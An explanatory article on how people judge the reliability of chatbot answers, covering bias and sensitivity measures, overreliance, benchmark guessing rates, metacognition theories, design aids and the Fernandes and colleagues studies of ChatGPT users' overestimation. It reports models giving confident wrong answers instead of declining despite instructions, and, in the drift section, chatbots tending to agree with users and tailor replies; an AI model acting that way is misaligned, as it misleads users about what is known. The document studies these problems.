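# Helping people judge how far to trust a chatbot's answer: confidence cues, follow-up prompts and reflection

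## What it means to trust a chatbot's answer to the right degree

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge amounts of existing text. A chatbot's answers are fluent and read much the same whether they are right or wrong, so users have to decide what to accept and what to check in each reply. Psychologists and researchers in human–computer interaction study how well people make these decisions, and designers have proposed changes to chatbots that might help.

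Suppose a law student is reading about *Loveless v. Diehl*, a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case, and asks a chatbot which county contained the 79-acre farm in dispute. The chatbot replies that the farm was in Polk County, Arkansas. The reply is specific and names a real county in the right state, but the farm was in Faulkner County. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses this question and reply as an example of an incorrect answer for a grading program. The student can't tell from the reply alone that it is wrong, because they don't already know the county and the sentence would read just as well with either name.

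The student needs calibrated trust, which is high when an answer is likely to be right and low when it is likely to be wrong. Because calibrated trust depends on the individual answer, becoming more or less trusting of chatbots in general does not necessarily bring someone closer to it.

### Judging the answer, the chatbot and oneself

Studies of trust in chatbots often mix three judgements that users make: whether a particular answer is correct (was the farm really in Polk County?), how often the chatbot gets questions like this right, and how well they themselves did on the task with the chatbot's help.

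A person can make one of these judgements well and another badly. If the chatbot answers 14 of the student's 20 legal questions correctly, the student might estimate its score at exactly 14 but have no idea which six answers to distrust. The student might also believe they had caught most of the errors by reading carefully, and expect a mark of 18 for work that earns 14.

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*, asked about the judgements separately. Their participants solved logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, the American entrance exam for law schools, with a ChatGPT window beside the problem. After each problem, participants rated their confidence in their response on a slider from "unsure" to "certain". In questionnaires, they also estimated their own performance with and without the AI,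 and the AI's performance on its own. Because the response they submitted could differ from what ChatGPT had suggested, the slider measured confidence in the joint result and only indirectly trust in the chatbot's reply.

Many surveys use cruder items, such as "How much do you trust this chatbot?", which measure only people's judgement about the chatbot. If ratings drop after designers add a warning, that doesn't show that users now catch more wrong answers.

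Judging one's own work is part of metacognition, the monitoring and steering of one's own thinking. In *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) describe it as a loop in which people assess how they are doing at a task (self-monitoring) and use that assessment to choose what to do next. The law student might prompt the chatbot again, read the court's opinion, or move on to the next question. Poor self-monitoring leads to poor choices. Fernandes and colleagues found that chatbot users tend to overestimate their scores, so they are likely to stop checking too soon.

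### Bias and sensitivity

Self-assessment can go wrong in two ways, and each needs its own measure. Bias is a person's estimated score minus the actual score, so a positive bias means overestimation. Sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. (The phrase "metacognitive accuracy" is best avoided. Fernandes and colleagues use it for how closely people's self-evaluations match their performance, while Liu and colleagues use it for sensitivity.)

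A common measure of sensitivity is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. The AUC is 1 if every right answer got higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing.

A small case shows how the two measures behave. The student hands in five answers and rates each from 0 to 100 for confidence. Three answers turn out to be right, and the student had rated them 90, 80 and 80. Two turn out to be wrong, with ratings of 80 and 70. To find the AUC, compare each right answer with each wrong one, which makes six pairs:

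- The right answer rated 90 beats both wrong answers and earns 2 points.
- Each right answer rated 80 beats the wrong answer rated 70 and ties with the wrong answer rated 80. That is 1.5 points each, or 3 points for the two.

The total is 5 points out of a possible 6, an AUC of 0.83. To find the bias, we read the ratings as percentages, which add up to an expected score of 4 out of 5. The student got 3, so the bias is +1 answer, or +20 percentage points.

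If a banner above the chat window warns that chatbots make mistakes, and the student responds by taking 20 points off every rating, the right answers are now rated 70, 60 and 60, and the wrong ones 60 and 50. The expected score falls to 3, which matches the actual score, so the bias is gone. But all six comparisons come out as they did before, so the AUC is still 0.83. The general warning has lowered the student's trust and made it more realistic on average, but the student is no better at telling which answers are wrong.

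The banner may still change what the student does. Suppose the student looks up any answer rated below 75. Without the banner, they look up only the wrong answer rated 70 and miss the other error. With the banner, every rating is below 75, so they look up all five answers and find both errors, but also spend time on three answers that were correct. That may be worthwhile when errors have serious consequences. The student could have done the same by deciding to check everything, which takes no sense of which answers are doubtful.

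Low bias doesn't guarantee high sensitivity, or the reverse. A student who rates all five answers at 60 when three are right has a bias of zero but an AUC of 0.5, because every pair is a tie. A student who rates the right answers 90, 80 and 80 and the wrong ones 60 and 50 has a perfect AUC but still overestimates, expecting 3.6 right answers and getting 3. Group averages can also mislead. If one person overestimates by four questions and another underestimates by four, their average bias is zero, although both misjudged themselves badly.

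The difficulty of the task can affect the AUC. Liu and colleagues describe a correction that psychologists take from signal detection theory, the statistics of telling a signal from noise. It divides meta-d′, which measures how well a person's confidence separates their right responses from their wrong ones, by d′, which measures how well the person does the task itself. The result estimates how good the person's self-monitoring is relative to their performance. The correction matters for research on chatbots because a chatbot can raise people's scores, so a plain comparison of AUCs between people with and without one may reflect the difference in performance as well as any difference in self-monitoring.

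### Overreliance and underreliance

Reliance is what people do with an answer, as distinct from how they rate it. Overreliance means accepting AI answers that are wrong, and underreliance means rejecting AI answers that are right. Researchers can express overreliance as a share of the AI's wrong answers and underreliance as a share of its right answers.

Reducing overreliance can leave people worse off. In the earlier example of 20 questions, the AI gets 14 right and 6 wrong. When the student rejects the AI's answer and supplies their own, they are right half the time. At first, they accept 13 of the 14 right answers and 5 of the 6 wrong ones. After designers add a feature that makes the student more careful, the student accepts 10 of the right answers and 3 of the wrong ones.

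| | Before the device | After the device |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted (of 14) | 13 | 10 |
| Wrong AI answers accepted (of 6) | 5 | 3 |
| AI answers rejected | 2 | 7 |
| Overreliance | 83% | 50% |
| Underreliance | 7% | 29% |
| Expected score (of 20) | 14 | 13.5 |

The student's expected score before the device is 13 for the right answers they accepted, plus half of the 2 they rejected, or 14. Afterwards it is 10 plus half of 7, or 13.5. The device would look like a success in a study that reported only overreliance, even though the student's expected score fell by half a point.

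The student's score fell even though they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Before the device, they accepted 93% of right answers and 83% of wrong ones, a gap of 10 percentage points. Afterwards, they accepted 71% and 50%, a gap of 21 points. Their score fell because three of the five answers they newly rejected (60%) were right, while the answers they replaced them with are right only 50% of the time. Rejecting an answer raises the expected score only if that answer is less likely to be right than the one the user would replace it with.

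The same drop in overreliance can therefore help a user who has a good way to check rejected answers and harm one who can only guess. If the student's own answers had been right 60% of the time, the device would have left the score unchanged at 14.2. If the student had instead looked up each rejected answer in a law library and got 90% of them right, the expected score would have risen from 14.8 to 16.3.

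For comparison, a student who accepts every answer gets 14 marks. The student in the example got the same score before using the device, so trying to select which answers to accept had gained that student nothing. A student who accepts all 14 right answers and rejects all 6 wrong ones can expect 17. Perfect discrimination therefore adds three marks for someone whose best fallback is a coin toss.

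### How often leading models guess

Users would have less to judge if chatbots reliably declined to answer when they lacked the facts. If the chatbot said "I don't know", the law student would know to read the court's opinion. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models decline in this way using AA-Omniscience, the test that produced the Polk County reply. The current version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and models must answer them without search or other tools. The instructions that Jackson and colleagues printed for the original version tell the model to say when it does not know, because that is better than a wrong answer.

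A grading model sorts the responses into four classes, which Jackson and colleagues illustrate with a question about the heating value of coal coke, a fuel, in million Btu per short ton. The figure 24.8 is correct. An answer of 25 is partially correct, and 28.0 is incorrect. A response that expresses uncertainty and gives no figure counts as not attempted. The firm then calculates what it calls the hallucination rate, using the formula in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*:

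hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

"Guessing rate" is a plainer name for it. It is the share of a model's failures in which the model gave a wrong answer instead of giving a partial one or declining. The formula does not include right answers.

Leading models differ widely on this measure. In late October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported rates of 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at their maximum effort settings, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. Three weeks later, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates for two new OpenAI models at maximum effort: 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

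Newer models do not always guess less. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a large improvement on the older version of the test, from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, then rose nine points on the new version. Accuracy, meanwhile, has risen steeply. In late 2025, the most accurate models that Jackson and colleagues tested got 39% of the questions right. Claude Fable 5.2, the current leader, gets 79%, even though Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the questions that had become too easy from the version it took.

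A user needs both a model's accuracy and its guessing rate to know how many wrong answers to expect. Claude Fable 5.2 has a net score of 67 on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It gets 79% right, so about 12% are wrong and 9% are partially correct or not attempted. It is the most accurate model on the test, but it still guesses on somewhat more than half of the questions it doesn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon gets 58% right and gives a wrong answer to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5 questions in 100. On 100 of these questions, Claude Fable 5.2 would give 21 more right answers than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 7 more wrong ones.

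Leaving aside partially correct answers, that user would get about 91 definite answers from Claude Fable 5.2, of which 79 (87%) would be right. A user who cannot tell which 12 are wrong, and whose own answers would be right less than 87% of the time, does best to accept all 91, including the 12 errors. Higher accuracy makes accepting everything a better policy, but it doesn't make the remaining errors easier to spot.

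These rates don't show how likely an everyday reply is to be wrong, because only an expert would be likely to answer the test questions, and many chatbots can search the web. Models are also instructed to give only the answer, which leaves little room for the hedges a longer reply might contain. A low rate doesn't prove knowledge either, since a model that declined every question would score zero. A small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. The rate can also vary with a model's settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4% on medium effort and 11% on high, so even a user who knows which model they are using may not know how readily it guesses.

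### Devices that might help

Designers have proposed several kinds of tools to give users information they need but can't see. One kind, feedback cues, includes anything in the interface that signals how reliable an answer is, such as a confidence label, hedged wording or a link to a source. These cues most directly affect the user's judgement about the answer, and they can improve it only if they differ between right answers and wrong ones. Like the banner in the example above, a label reading "may contain errors" on every reply doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones.

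Most of the other techniques add friction, a deliberate obstacle or extra step that slows or redirects the use of a chatbot. Some require more than one prompt, have the chatbot ask the user questions, or delay the answer, in the hope that a second look will catch mistakes missed at first.

Cognitive forcing functions are design features meant to make people think before they accept AI advice, for instance by having them give their own answer first. The law student would have to name a county, or admit to having no idea, before seeing the chatbot's reply. Designers can also ask for self-explanation, where users put their understanding or reasoning into words. A student who has to explain why the farm must have been in Polk County may notice that the only reason is the chatbot's answer.

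Reflection prompts are questions from the interface about the user's goals, understanding or checking, such as "How would you verify this?" Feedback on self-assessment shows users how their estimated score compares with their actual one. This feedback could teach the student to expect 14 right answers instead of 18, but still leave them unable to tell which six are wrong.

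## Theories of why people misjudge AI answers and what might help

Most of these devices come from psychological research on how people judge their own thinking. The theories give different reasons why people misjudge AI answers, so they also differ on which devices should help.

### Confidence from ease and speed

People who solve a problem usually can't see directly whether their answer is right. Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, argue that people infer this from cues, such as how quickly the answer came to mind or how familiar the material feels. How certain they feel as a result determines whether they stop and act on the answer, keep thinking, or ask for help.

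Psychologists study this process by asking participants to give the first answer that comes to mind, rate how right it feels, and then reconsider it and answer again. When the first answer feels right, participants spend little time reconsidering it and seldom change it. But answers that come quickly tend to feel right whether or not they are correct.

In another experiment that Ackerman and Thompson review, participants saw a problem, such as an anagram or an equation, and then judged a proposed solution. They accepted both correct and incorrect solutions more often when the solutions appeared after 50 milliseconds than after 150 or 300. Chatbot users are in a similar position, because they also judge answers they didn't produce. But the delays were fractions of a second, so the experiment doesn't show whether people trust a two-second reply more than a twenty-second one.

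How easy a problem feels can be a useful cue. People are less confident about problems that bring two conflicting answers to mind, and those problems really are harder. But ease can also mislead people. They judge HIWEN to be an easier anagram of "whine" than HNWEI, although pronounceable anagrams like HIWEN are harder to solve.

A chatbot's wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones, as the Polk County reply shows, so ease of reading becomes a less reliable sign of correctness. If smooth prose makes the student more confident in every answer by the same amount, it raises their bias and leaves their sensitivity unchanged. If the student also relies on smoothness instead of a better cue, such as whether the court's opinion names the county, their sensitivity falls.

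On this theory, a confidence label or source link helps if it is a better guide to correctness than fluency is. Slowing the chatbot down would reduce some misplaced confidence, but it would also reduce users' confidence in correct answers.

### What chatbots demand of their users

In *The Metacognitive Demands and Opportunities of Generative AI*, Tankelevitch, Scott and colleagues (2023) apply this research to chatbots and other generative tools. They compare the user to a manager who delegates work to a team. The manager has to know what they want, divide the job into tasks, judge what comes back, and decide which jobs to delegate.

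Prompting requires users to spell out goals they normally leave unspoken. Someone writing to a senior colleague adopts a suitable tone without thinking, but may have to tell a chatbot who the reader is and what tone to use. If the draft is poor, the user must work out whether the prompt was unclear, the task was too hard for the system, or the poor result was down to chance, and then adjust their approach. In one study that Tankelevitch and colleagues cite, people without expertise in AI avoided effective prompts even after an interviewer had shown them that the prompts worked.

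To evaluate a chatbot's output, users need an accurate sense of their own ability to judge it. In a study of AI advice on chess, participants' self-confidence predicted how much they relied on the AI, but their confidence in the AI did not. The AI in that study advised on decisions rather than generating text, and Tankelevitch and colleagues found no comparable experiments on generative AI.

Long outputs add a further difficulty. In experiments on reasoning problems, the longer people spent on a problem, the less sure they were of the answers they accepted, even when they could reply "I don't know". A student checking a ten-page memo may likewise settle for less certainty than one checking a single sentence. If a chatbot produces the memo quickly, the student may also be more confident in both the memo and their own ability to assess it.

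Users also have to decide when to use AI, which means comparing how well they would do with and without it. Studies of reminders and online search find that people who are less confident in their abilities use outside help more, even after researchers account for their actual ability. A capable but unsure student may therefore give AI work they would have done well alone.

Tankelevitch and colleagues propose two responses. Designers can support users' metacognition, for example by asking the law student what they need the county for and whether they could recognise a wrong one. Or they can reduce the demand on it by having the system do some of the monitoring, for example by highlighting the parts of a reply the model is uncertain about. The two overlap, since advice on how to prompt does some of both.

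Asking the student a question adds work and helps only if the student can answer it. Highlighting based on the model's certainty saves work, but the student then relies on the model to catch errors, which it can't do if it is no less certain when it is wrong.

Tankelevitch and colleagues accept that support may add to cognitive load, the total mental effort a task takes. They hypothesize that better monitoring will save more effort than the support adds. They also cite a study of students in which gradually withdrawing the prompts produced the largest gains in performance, perhaps because the students had learned to ask themselves the questions.

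The framework is hard to refute because almost any trouble with a chatbot can count as an unmet demand, so it is more useful for identifying where users can go wrong. It also gives a reason for interrupting people. Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues (2026) applied it to people asking a chatbot about health in *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents*, and note that people often don't monitor their understanding until they run into difficulty or someone prompts them to. A fluent reply removes the difficulty, so a designer who wants users to reflect may have to prompt them.

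### The illusion of explanatory depth

The idea of asking users to explain themselves comes from a 2002 finding by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil. They found that people think they understand how things work better than they do, an overestimate called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants rated their understanding of 48 items, such as zippers and can openers, on a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items and rated their understanding again, this time lower.

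One explanation is that people confuse knowing what a thing does with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker, who asks how it works but wants operating instructions and has no use for an account of short-range radio waves. People may also feel that they know whatever they can easily look up. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that this illusion will grow as search engines and AI make answers easier to get.

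A student who has read a chatbot's clear summary of why the Arkansas court ruled as it did may feel they follow the reasoning. If they have to write it out, they may find a step they can't supply and go back to check it. The theory gives less reason to expect this with a fact such as the county, because Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimate their knowledge of facts, such as national capitals, less than their knowledge of mechanisms.

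This argument for self-explanation assumes that explaining something exposes gaps in the explainer's knowledge of that particular thing. Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*. Their participants rated six items, explained one, and then rated all six again. In the second and third experiments, a control group copied out a description of a bedroom instead of explaining anything. The first two experiments used only mechanical devices, and the third added natural phenomena and economic questions.

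| Average fall in rated understanding (seven-point scale) | Item explained | Items not explained | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (240 people) | 0.39 | 0.54 | none |
| Experiment 2 (327 people) | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Experiment 3 (264 people) | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.15 |

People also thought they knew less about helicopters after trying to explain how a zipper works. Ratings fell somewhat even in the control group, so part of the usual effect comes from rating things twice. Meyers and colleagues warn against concluding that explaining something else works better, because the pattern varied from item to item, but the results look more like a general loss of confidence than the discovery of particular gaps. In a chatbot, such a loss of confidence would work like the earlier warning banner, lowering bias without raising sensitivity.

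Losing confidence in themselves could even make people rely on a chatbot more. In earlier work by the same laboratory, people who had failed to explain an economic issue revised their opinions more towards the view of professional economists than towards that of the public. The same happened when they had failed to explain something unrelated, such as how a helicopter takes off. After failing to explain something, users who regard the chatbot as the expert might defer to it, whether it is right or wrong.

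### Two kinds of thinking

Cognitive forcing functions, such as those Buçinca and colleagues tested in 2021, draw on the idea that people think in two ways. Gaviria and Corredor describe Type 1 thinking as fast, automatic and undemanding, and Type 2 thinking as slow, controlled and heavily reliant on working memory. A standard illustration is a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think of 10 cents, which would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

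On this account, a chatbot's reply is like the 10-cent answer, a ready answer that people accept unless something makes them work through the problem. Asking them to answer first, or making them wait, is supposed to start Type 2 thinking before they accept the reply.

The evidence that analytic thinking improves self-assessment is mostly correlational. People who do well on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem tend to show a smaller illusion of explanatory depth. Gaviria and Corredor tried to manipulate analytic thinking by giving students memory tasks while they rated their understanding of historical events. The extra load had no direct effect on the illusion. In exploratory analyses, students who did worse on the memory tasks showed a larger illusion, but that may reflect differences between the students.

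Extra thinking time often changes little, too. Participants in the two-answer experiments often keep their first answer when they reconsider, and Ackerman and Thompson report that when the final answer is right, it was often right from the start. They think most people could solve the bat-and-ball puzzle but don't take the time. Cognitive forcing should work best on problems of that kind. It should help less when people lack the information they need, as when the law student had no way to work out that the 79-acre farm was in Faulkner County.

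### Drift over long use

The theories so far concern single answers or tasks. *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* (Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues, 2026) argues that judgement also changes over weeks of use. People's existing beliefs shape what they ask, and chatbots tend to agree with users and tailor replies to them. As people leave more of the comparing and checking to chatbots, they consider fewer alternatives and become more confident without learning anything new. The paper calls gradual changes in belief and confidence "cognitive drift", and the resulting changes in what people check, delegate and do "behavioural drift". For example, someone who began by exploring political arguments with a chatbot may end up sharing its claims without checking them.

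Drift can happen even if every answer is accurate, because a run of agreeable and correct replies can still narrow what a person asks. It can also be harmless or useful, as when someone is learning a subject. Lopez-Lopez and colleagues are concerned about drift that people don't notice. They propose teaching users simple if–then rules for four moments:

| Moment | When to act | What to do |
|---|---|---|
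| Starting | The task could have real consequences | Decide whether the AI is a tool, an adviser or a brainstorming partner, and consult an independent source |
| During the exchange | The user feels very confident, or the reply seems unusually smooth | Ask for the strongest counterargument, or for the same content in another style |
| Over days or weeks | The user keeps rephrasing one question, or a regular review is due | Pause, or ask for alternatives and reasons the framing might mislead |
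| Before acting | The user is about to act on a judgement the AI supported | Make an independent check in proportion to the stakes, and delay if they are high |

The paper is a theoretical proposal and reports no data on whether confidence drifts or whether the rules prevent it. A test would have to follow the same people over time and record what they check as well as what they believe.

Rules triggered by the stakes or a schedule look more promising than the one for use during an exchange, which requires people to notice that they feel too confident. If the theory is right, that kind of monitoring is likely to fail. Asking the chatbot for a counterargument helps only users who can weigh the two sides, because a chatbot can write a persuasive case against a correct answer. Looking up the court's opinion, by contrast, gives the student information that doesn't depend on the chatbot.

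### What reflection can and can't reveal

Thinking harder about an answer improves sensitivity only if it turns up something that differs between right and wrong answers. The person may remember a relevant fact, find a contradiction or work out the answer independently. Without any of these, extra effort can lower or raise confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Ackerman and Thompson review studies in which people kept gathering objectively useless information, even when they had to pay for it. One possible reason is that more information makes people feel surer whether or not it helps.

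In the earlier set of 20 legal questions, the chatbot gets 14 right. Suppose a student answers them all first and gets 7 of those 14 right, along with 3 of the other 6. Suppose also that the student and the chatbot never give the same wrong answer. They will agree on 7 answers, all correct, and disagree on 13. Of those 13, the chatbot has 7 right, the student has 3 right, and both are wrong on the other 3. By looking up only those 13, the student can find all six of the chatbot's errors.

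A student who can't look anything up should still accept the chatbot's answer whenever the two disagree, because it is right more often than the student is. Answering first shows the student which answers to check, but it doesn't improve their score until they can check them. A student who knows none of the answers will disagree with the chatbot on all 20 and so won't learn which to check. In practice, people and chatbots sometimes make the same mistakes, so agreement is less reassuring than in this example.

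*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) compared people who said they could solve a problem with people who were less sure. The first group could check the AI's answer without an explanation. Among people who were somewhat familiar with the problem but doubted they could solve it, a short summary of the model's reasoning was the most misleading kind of explanation, and points for and against the answer worked best. The summary gave these users more to think about, but they couldn't easily spot its errors.

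Even training can correct bias without improving sensitivity. Ackerman and Thompson describe a study that taught university students to solve difficult syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. The students became less overconfident but no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones.

### Predictions that experiments can check

- Faster or smoother replies will raise confidence in right and wrong answers by similar amounts, increasing bias without improving sensitivity.
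- Confidence labels and highlighting will improve sensitivity only where the signal differs between right and wrong answers.
- If explaining exposes particular gaps, users will become less confident mainly about what they explained badly. If it causes a general loss of confidence, their ratings will fall across the board, and some users may defer to the chatbot more.
- Having users answer first will reduce overreliance most on problems they could solve themselves, and least on facts they don't know.
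- Reflection prompts will help people who have relevant knowledge or a way to check, and will mostly change the average confidence of everyone else.
- Over weeks of use, people will become more confident and check less, even if their accuracy stays the same. Those who learn rules for checking will keep doing it.

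## Experiments measuring how well chatbot users judge their own results

How much these aids need to correct depends on how badly people judge their results without them. The most direct measurements come from two studies by Fernandes and colleagues, in which participants solved law-school logic problems with a ChatGPT window open alongside. *Computers in Human Behavior* published the work online in October 2025 as "AI makes you smarter but none the wiser". The figures below come from the preprint. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, gives the same sample sizes and similar rounded results for the journal version.

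### Estimates higher than anyone's score

In the first study, 246 people in the United States answered 20 multiple-choice questions with ChatGPT, which ran the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. For one question, they read a short argument about when lie detectors are worthless and chose which of five statements its author implied. Participants had to send at least one prompt per question, with no upper limit, and a button let them copy the question for pasting into the chat. After the last question, they gave the estimates described below.

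| First study | Average out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Earlier sample without AI (3,543 people) | 9.45 |
| Participants using ChatGPT | 12.98 |
| GPT-4o alone (100 runs) | 13.65 |
| Participants' estimate of their own score | 16.50 |
| Participants' estimate of GPT-4o's score alone | 17.74 |

The bias was therefore about +3.5 questions. Nobody scored above 16, so the average participant claimed a better result than anyone achieved.

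Participants were just as wrong about the chatbot, whose score they overestimated by about four questions. Judging by the spread of these estimates, a few people entered numbers above 20, but the 59 participants who scored exactly 14 showed no sign of such entries, and their average estimate of the chatbot's score was still 17.7. Someone who believes that ChatGPT gets nearly 18 questions right, and mostly copies its answers, will expect to score about 17. Much of participants' apparent overconfidence in themselves may therefore be overconfidence in the chatbot. Correcting people's idea of the chatbot's accuracy could remove a good part of the bias without teaching them anything about their own reasoning.

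People working with ChatGPT answered about 3.5 more questions correctly than the earlier sample, but on average they did slightly worse than ChatGPT alone. Fernandes and colleagues point out that 55% of participants beat the model. However, the model's average was 13.65, so a score of 14 was enough to beat it, and someone who copied ChatGPT's answer to every question would often have reached 14 by luck.

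Participants' confidence in an answer was only weakly related to whether that answer was right. On the 100-point slider, they gave their right answers an average of 82 and their wrong ones 77. The average AUC was 0.62, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. For 36 of the 246 participants, confidence was no better than guessing or tended to be higher on wrong answers.

### People without AI were just as far off

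These results don't show that ChatGPT made anyone worse at judging themselves, because people overestimate their scores on logic tests without AI too. For the second study, Fernandes and colleagues recruited their own comparison group. They analysed 245 people who used ChatGPT and 207 who worked alone on the same 20 questions. They also promised a bonus to those whose estimates came close to their actual scores, in case participants in the first study simply hadn't tried to keep track. (Everyone received the 50 pence in the end.)

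| Second study | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actual score (of 20) | 13.31 | 9.71 |
| Estimated score | 17.13 | 13.62 |
| Bias | +3.82 | +3.91 |
| Confidence in right answers (of 100) | 86 | 78 |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 83 | 73 |
| AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

ChatGPT raised scores by 3.6 questions and people's estimates of their own scores by 3.5. The groups with and without ChatGPT both overestimated their scores by nearly four questions, and both were about equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. The preprint's average for the group without AI doesn't quite match its separate averages for members of that group who had and hadn't taken the admission test before, which imply 9.52. With that figure, the group would have overestimated by 4.1 questions, so the comparison would look slightly better for the ChatGPT users.

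The confidence sliders point to a similar conclusion. If we read the ratings as percentages, which participants may not have intended, ChatGPT users were about 85% confident on average and 67% correct, a gap of 18 points. People working alone were about 75% confident and 49% correct, a gap of 27 points. Nothing here suggests that self-assessment was worse with the chatbot.

The second study, which made the closer comparison, found that the gap between actual and estimated scores did not widen with AI. Press coverage mostly missed this. The title of the press release from HIIT, a research institute in Helsinki, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, presents AI as the cause. Koch rejects the popular claim that AI simply amplifies overconfidence among the unskilled, but still draws the gap as widening with AI. The first study gives some support for a widening gap, because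 its participants were more biased than the earlier sample. But the people in that sample took the test for a different research team and had no chatbot window or copy button.

The nearly equal AUCs are harder to interpret because Fernandes and colleagues compared them without the correction for performance described earlier. The two groups might still differ in how well they monitor themselves relative to how well they perform.

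The bonus for accurate estimates did not visibly help. Participants with ChatGPT overestimated their scores by 3.8 questions with the bonus and by 3.5 without it. These were separate samples, so this is only a rough test, but it gives little reason to think that people would have judged themselves accurately if they had been more motivated.

Both studies can measure how much users misjudge their own results and how this varies between people, but not whether a different interface would help, because all participants who had AI used the same chat window. Fernandes and colleagues suggest follow-up prompts and questions that make users explain their reasoning, but they tested neither.

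### What happened to the Dunning–Kruger pattern

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that people who do badly on a test overestimate themselves most, while people who do well tend to underestimate themselves slightly. They argued that recognising a good solution to a problem takes the same skill as solving it. Fernandes and colleagues report that this pattern, the Dunning–Kruger effect, disappears when people use ChatGPT.

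A simple comparison of low and high scorers seems to contradict them. In the first study, the lowest-scoring group averaged 10.8 and estimated 15.3, an overestimate of 4.5 questions. The highest-scoring group got 16 and estimated 17.7, an overestimate of 1.7. In the second study, the lowest quarter also overestimated more than the highest, both with and without ChatGPT.

Such comparisons can mislead, though. A person who scores 16 can overestimate by at most four questions, while a person who scores 8 has room for twelve. Low scorers also include people who were unlucky on the day and whose estimates reflect how they usually do. Fernandes and colleagues therefore fitted a statistical model that separates two sources of error. Each person has a skill level θ (theta), and the model predicts:

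- actual share of right answers = Φ(θ)
- estimated share of right answers = Φ((θ + b) ÷ σ)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which converts any number to a share between 0 and 1 and converts zero to one half. The bias parameter b shifts everyone's estimate in the same direction. The parameter σ (sigma), which the paper calls metacognitive noise, represents how little people know about their own skill. When σ is 1, estimates follow skill fully. A larger σ pulls everyone's estimate towards 10 out of 20, as if people who couldn't judge their skill had guessed near the middle. Low scorers then estimate too high and high scorers too low. In this model, the Dunning–Kruger effect requires both a positive b and a σ above 1.

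Putting the paper's central values into these formulas gives the following estimates for four people of different ability.

| Actual score | First study, earlier sample without AI (b = 0.23, σ = 1.78) | First study, with ChatGPT (b = 0.45, σ = 1.01) | Second study, without AI (b = 0.75, σ = 1.53) | Second study, with ChatGPT (b = 0.63, σ = 1.13) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.7 |
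| 10 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 13.8 | 14.2 |
| 14 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 16.0 | 16.9 |
| 18 | 16.0 | 19.1 | 18.2 | 19.1 |

In the earlier sample, which shows the classic pattern, people who score 6 overestimate their score by nearly three points and people who score 18 underestimate theirs by two. With ChatGPT, people who score 6 and people who score 10 both overestimate by 3.4 points. The overestimate shrinks for better performers only because nobody can estimate more than 20. This explains how the effect can vanish from the model while the lowest scorers still overestimate most in the simple comparison.

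The evidence for the disappearance is strong in the first study, where the plausible ranges for σ don't overlap (0.84 to 1.19 with ChatGPT, 1.69 to 1.88 without). It is weaker in the second study, where the ranges overlap (0.93 to 1.36 with ChatGPT, 1.18 to 1.96 without), although the estimate is again lower with ChatGPT.

ChatGPT gave nearly everyone similar answers, so scores bunched together, with more than half of the first study's participants scoring 14, 15 or 16. This left less difference in performance for people to misjudge, so the result shouldn't be read as an improvement in self-knowledge. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that AI may have made participants equally skilled and equally unaware of how they had done. Designers therefore can't expect the strongest performers to need less help with self-assessment.

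### Does knowing about AI make people worse judges?

Participants who used ChatGPT also filled in a 31-item AI literacy questionnaire, rating their technical understanding of AI, their ability to appraise it critically and their ability to apply it. Those who rated their technical understanding higher tended to overestimate their scores more, with correlations of 0.21 in the first study and 0.20 in the second.

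These correlations are small, and squaring them shows that technical understanding accounts for about 4% of the variation in overestimation. In the first study, people one standard deviation above average in claimed technical understanding overestimated by about 0.8 of a question more than the average person. The other two scales correlated more weakly with overestimation, and only one of their four correlations was statistically significant. None of the three scales predicted how well people scored.

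In the second study, people who claimed more technical understanding had slightly lower sensitivity (the correlation between claimed understanding and AUC was −0.21). In the first study the correlation was −0.10 and could have been chance. If the link is real, knowing how language models work doesn't help people spot a particular wrong answer, and may be associated with being worse at it.

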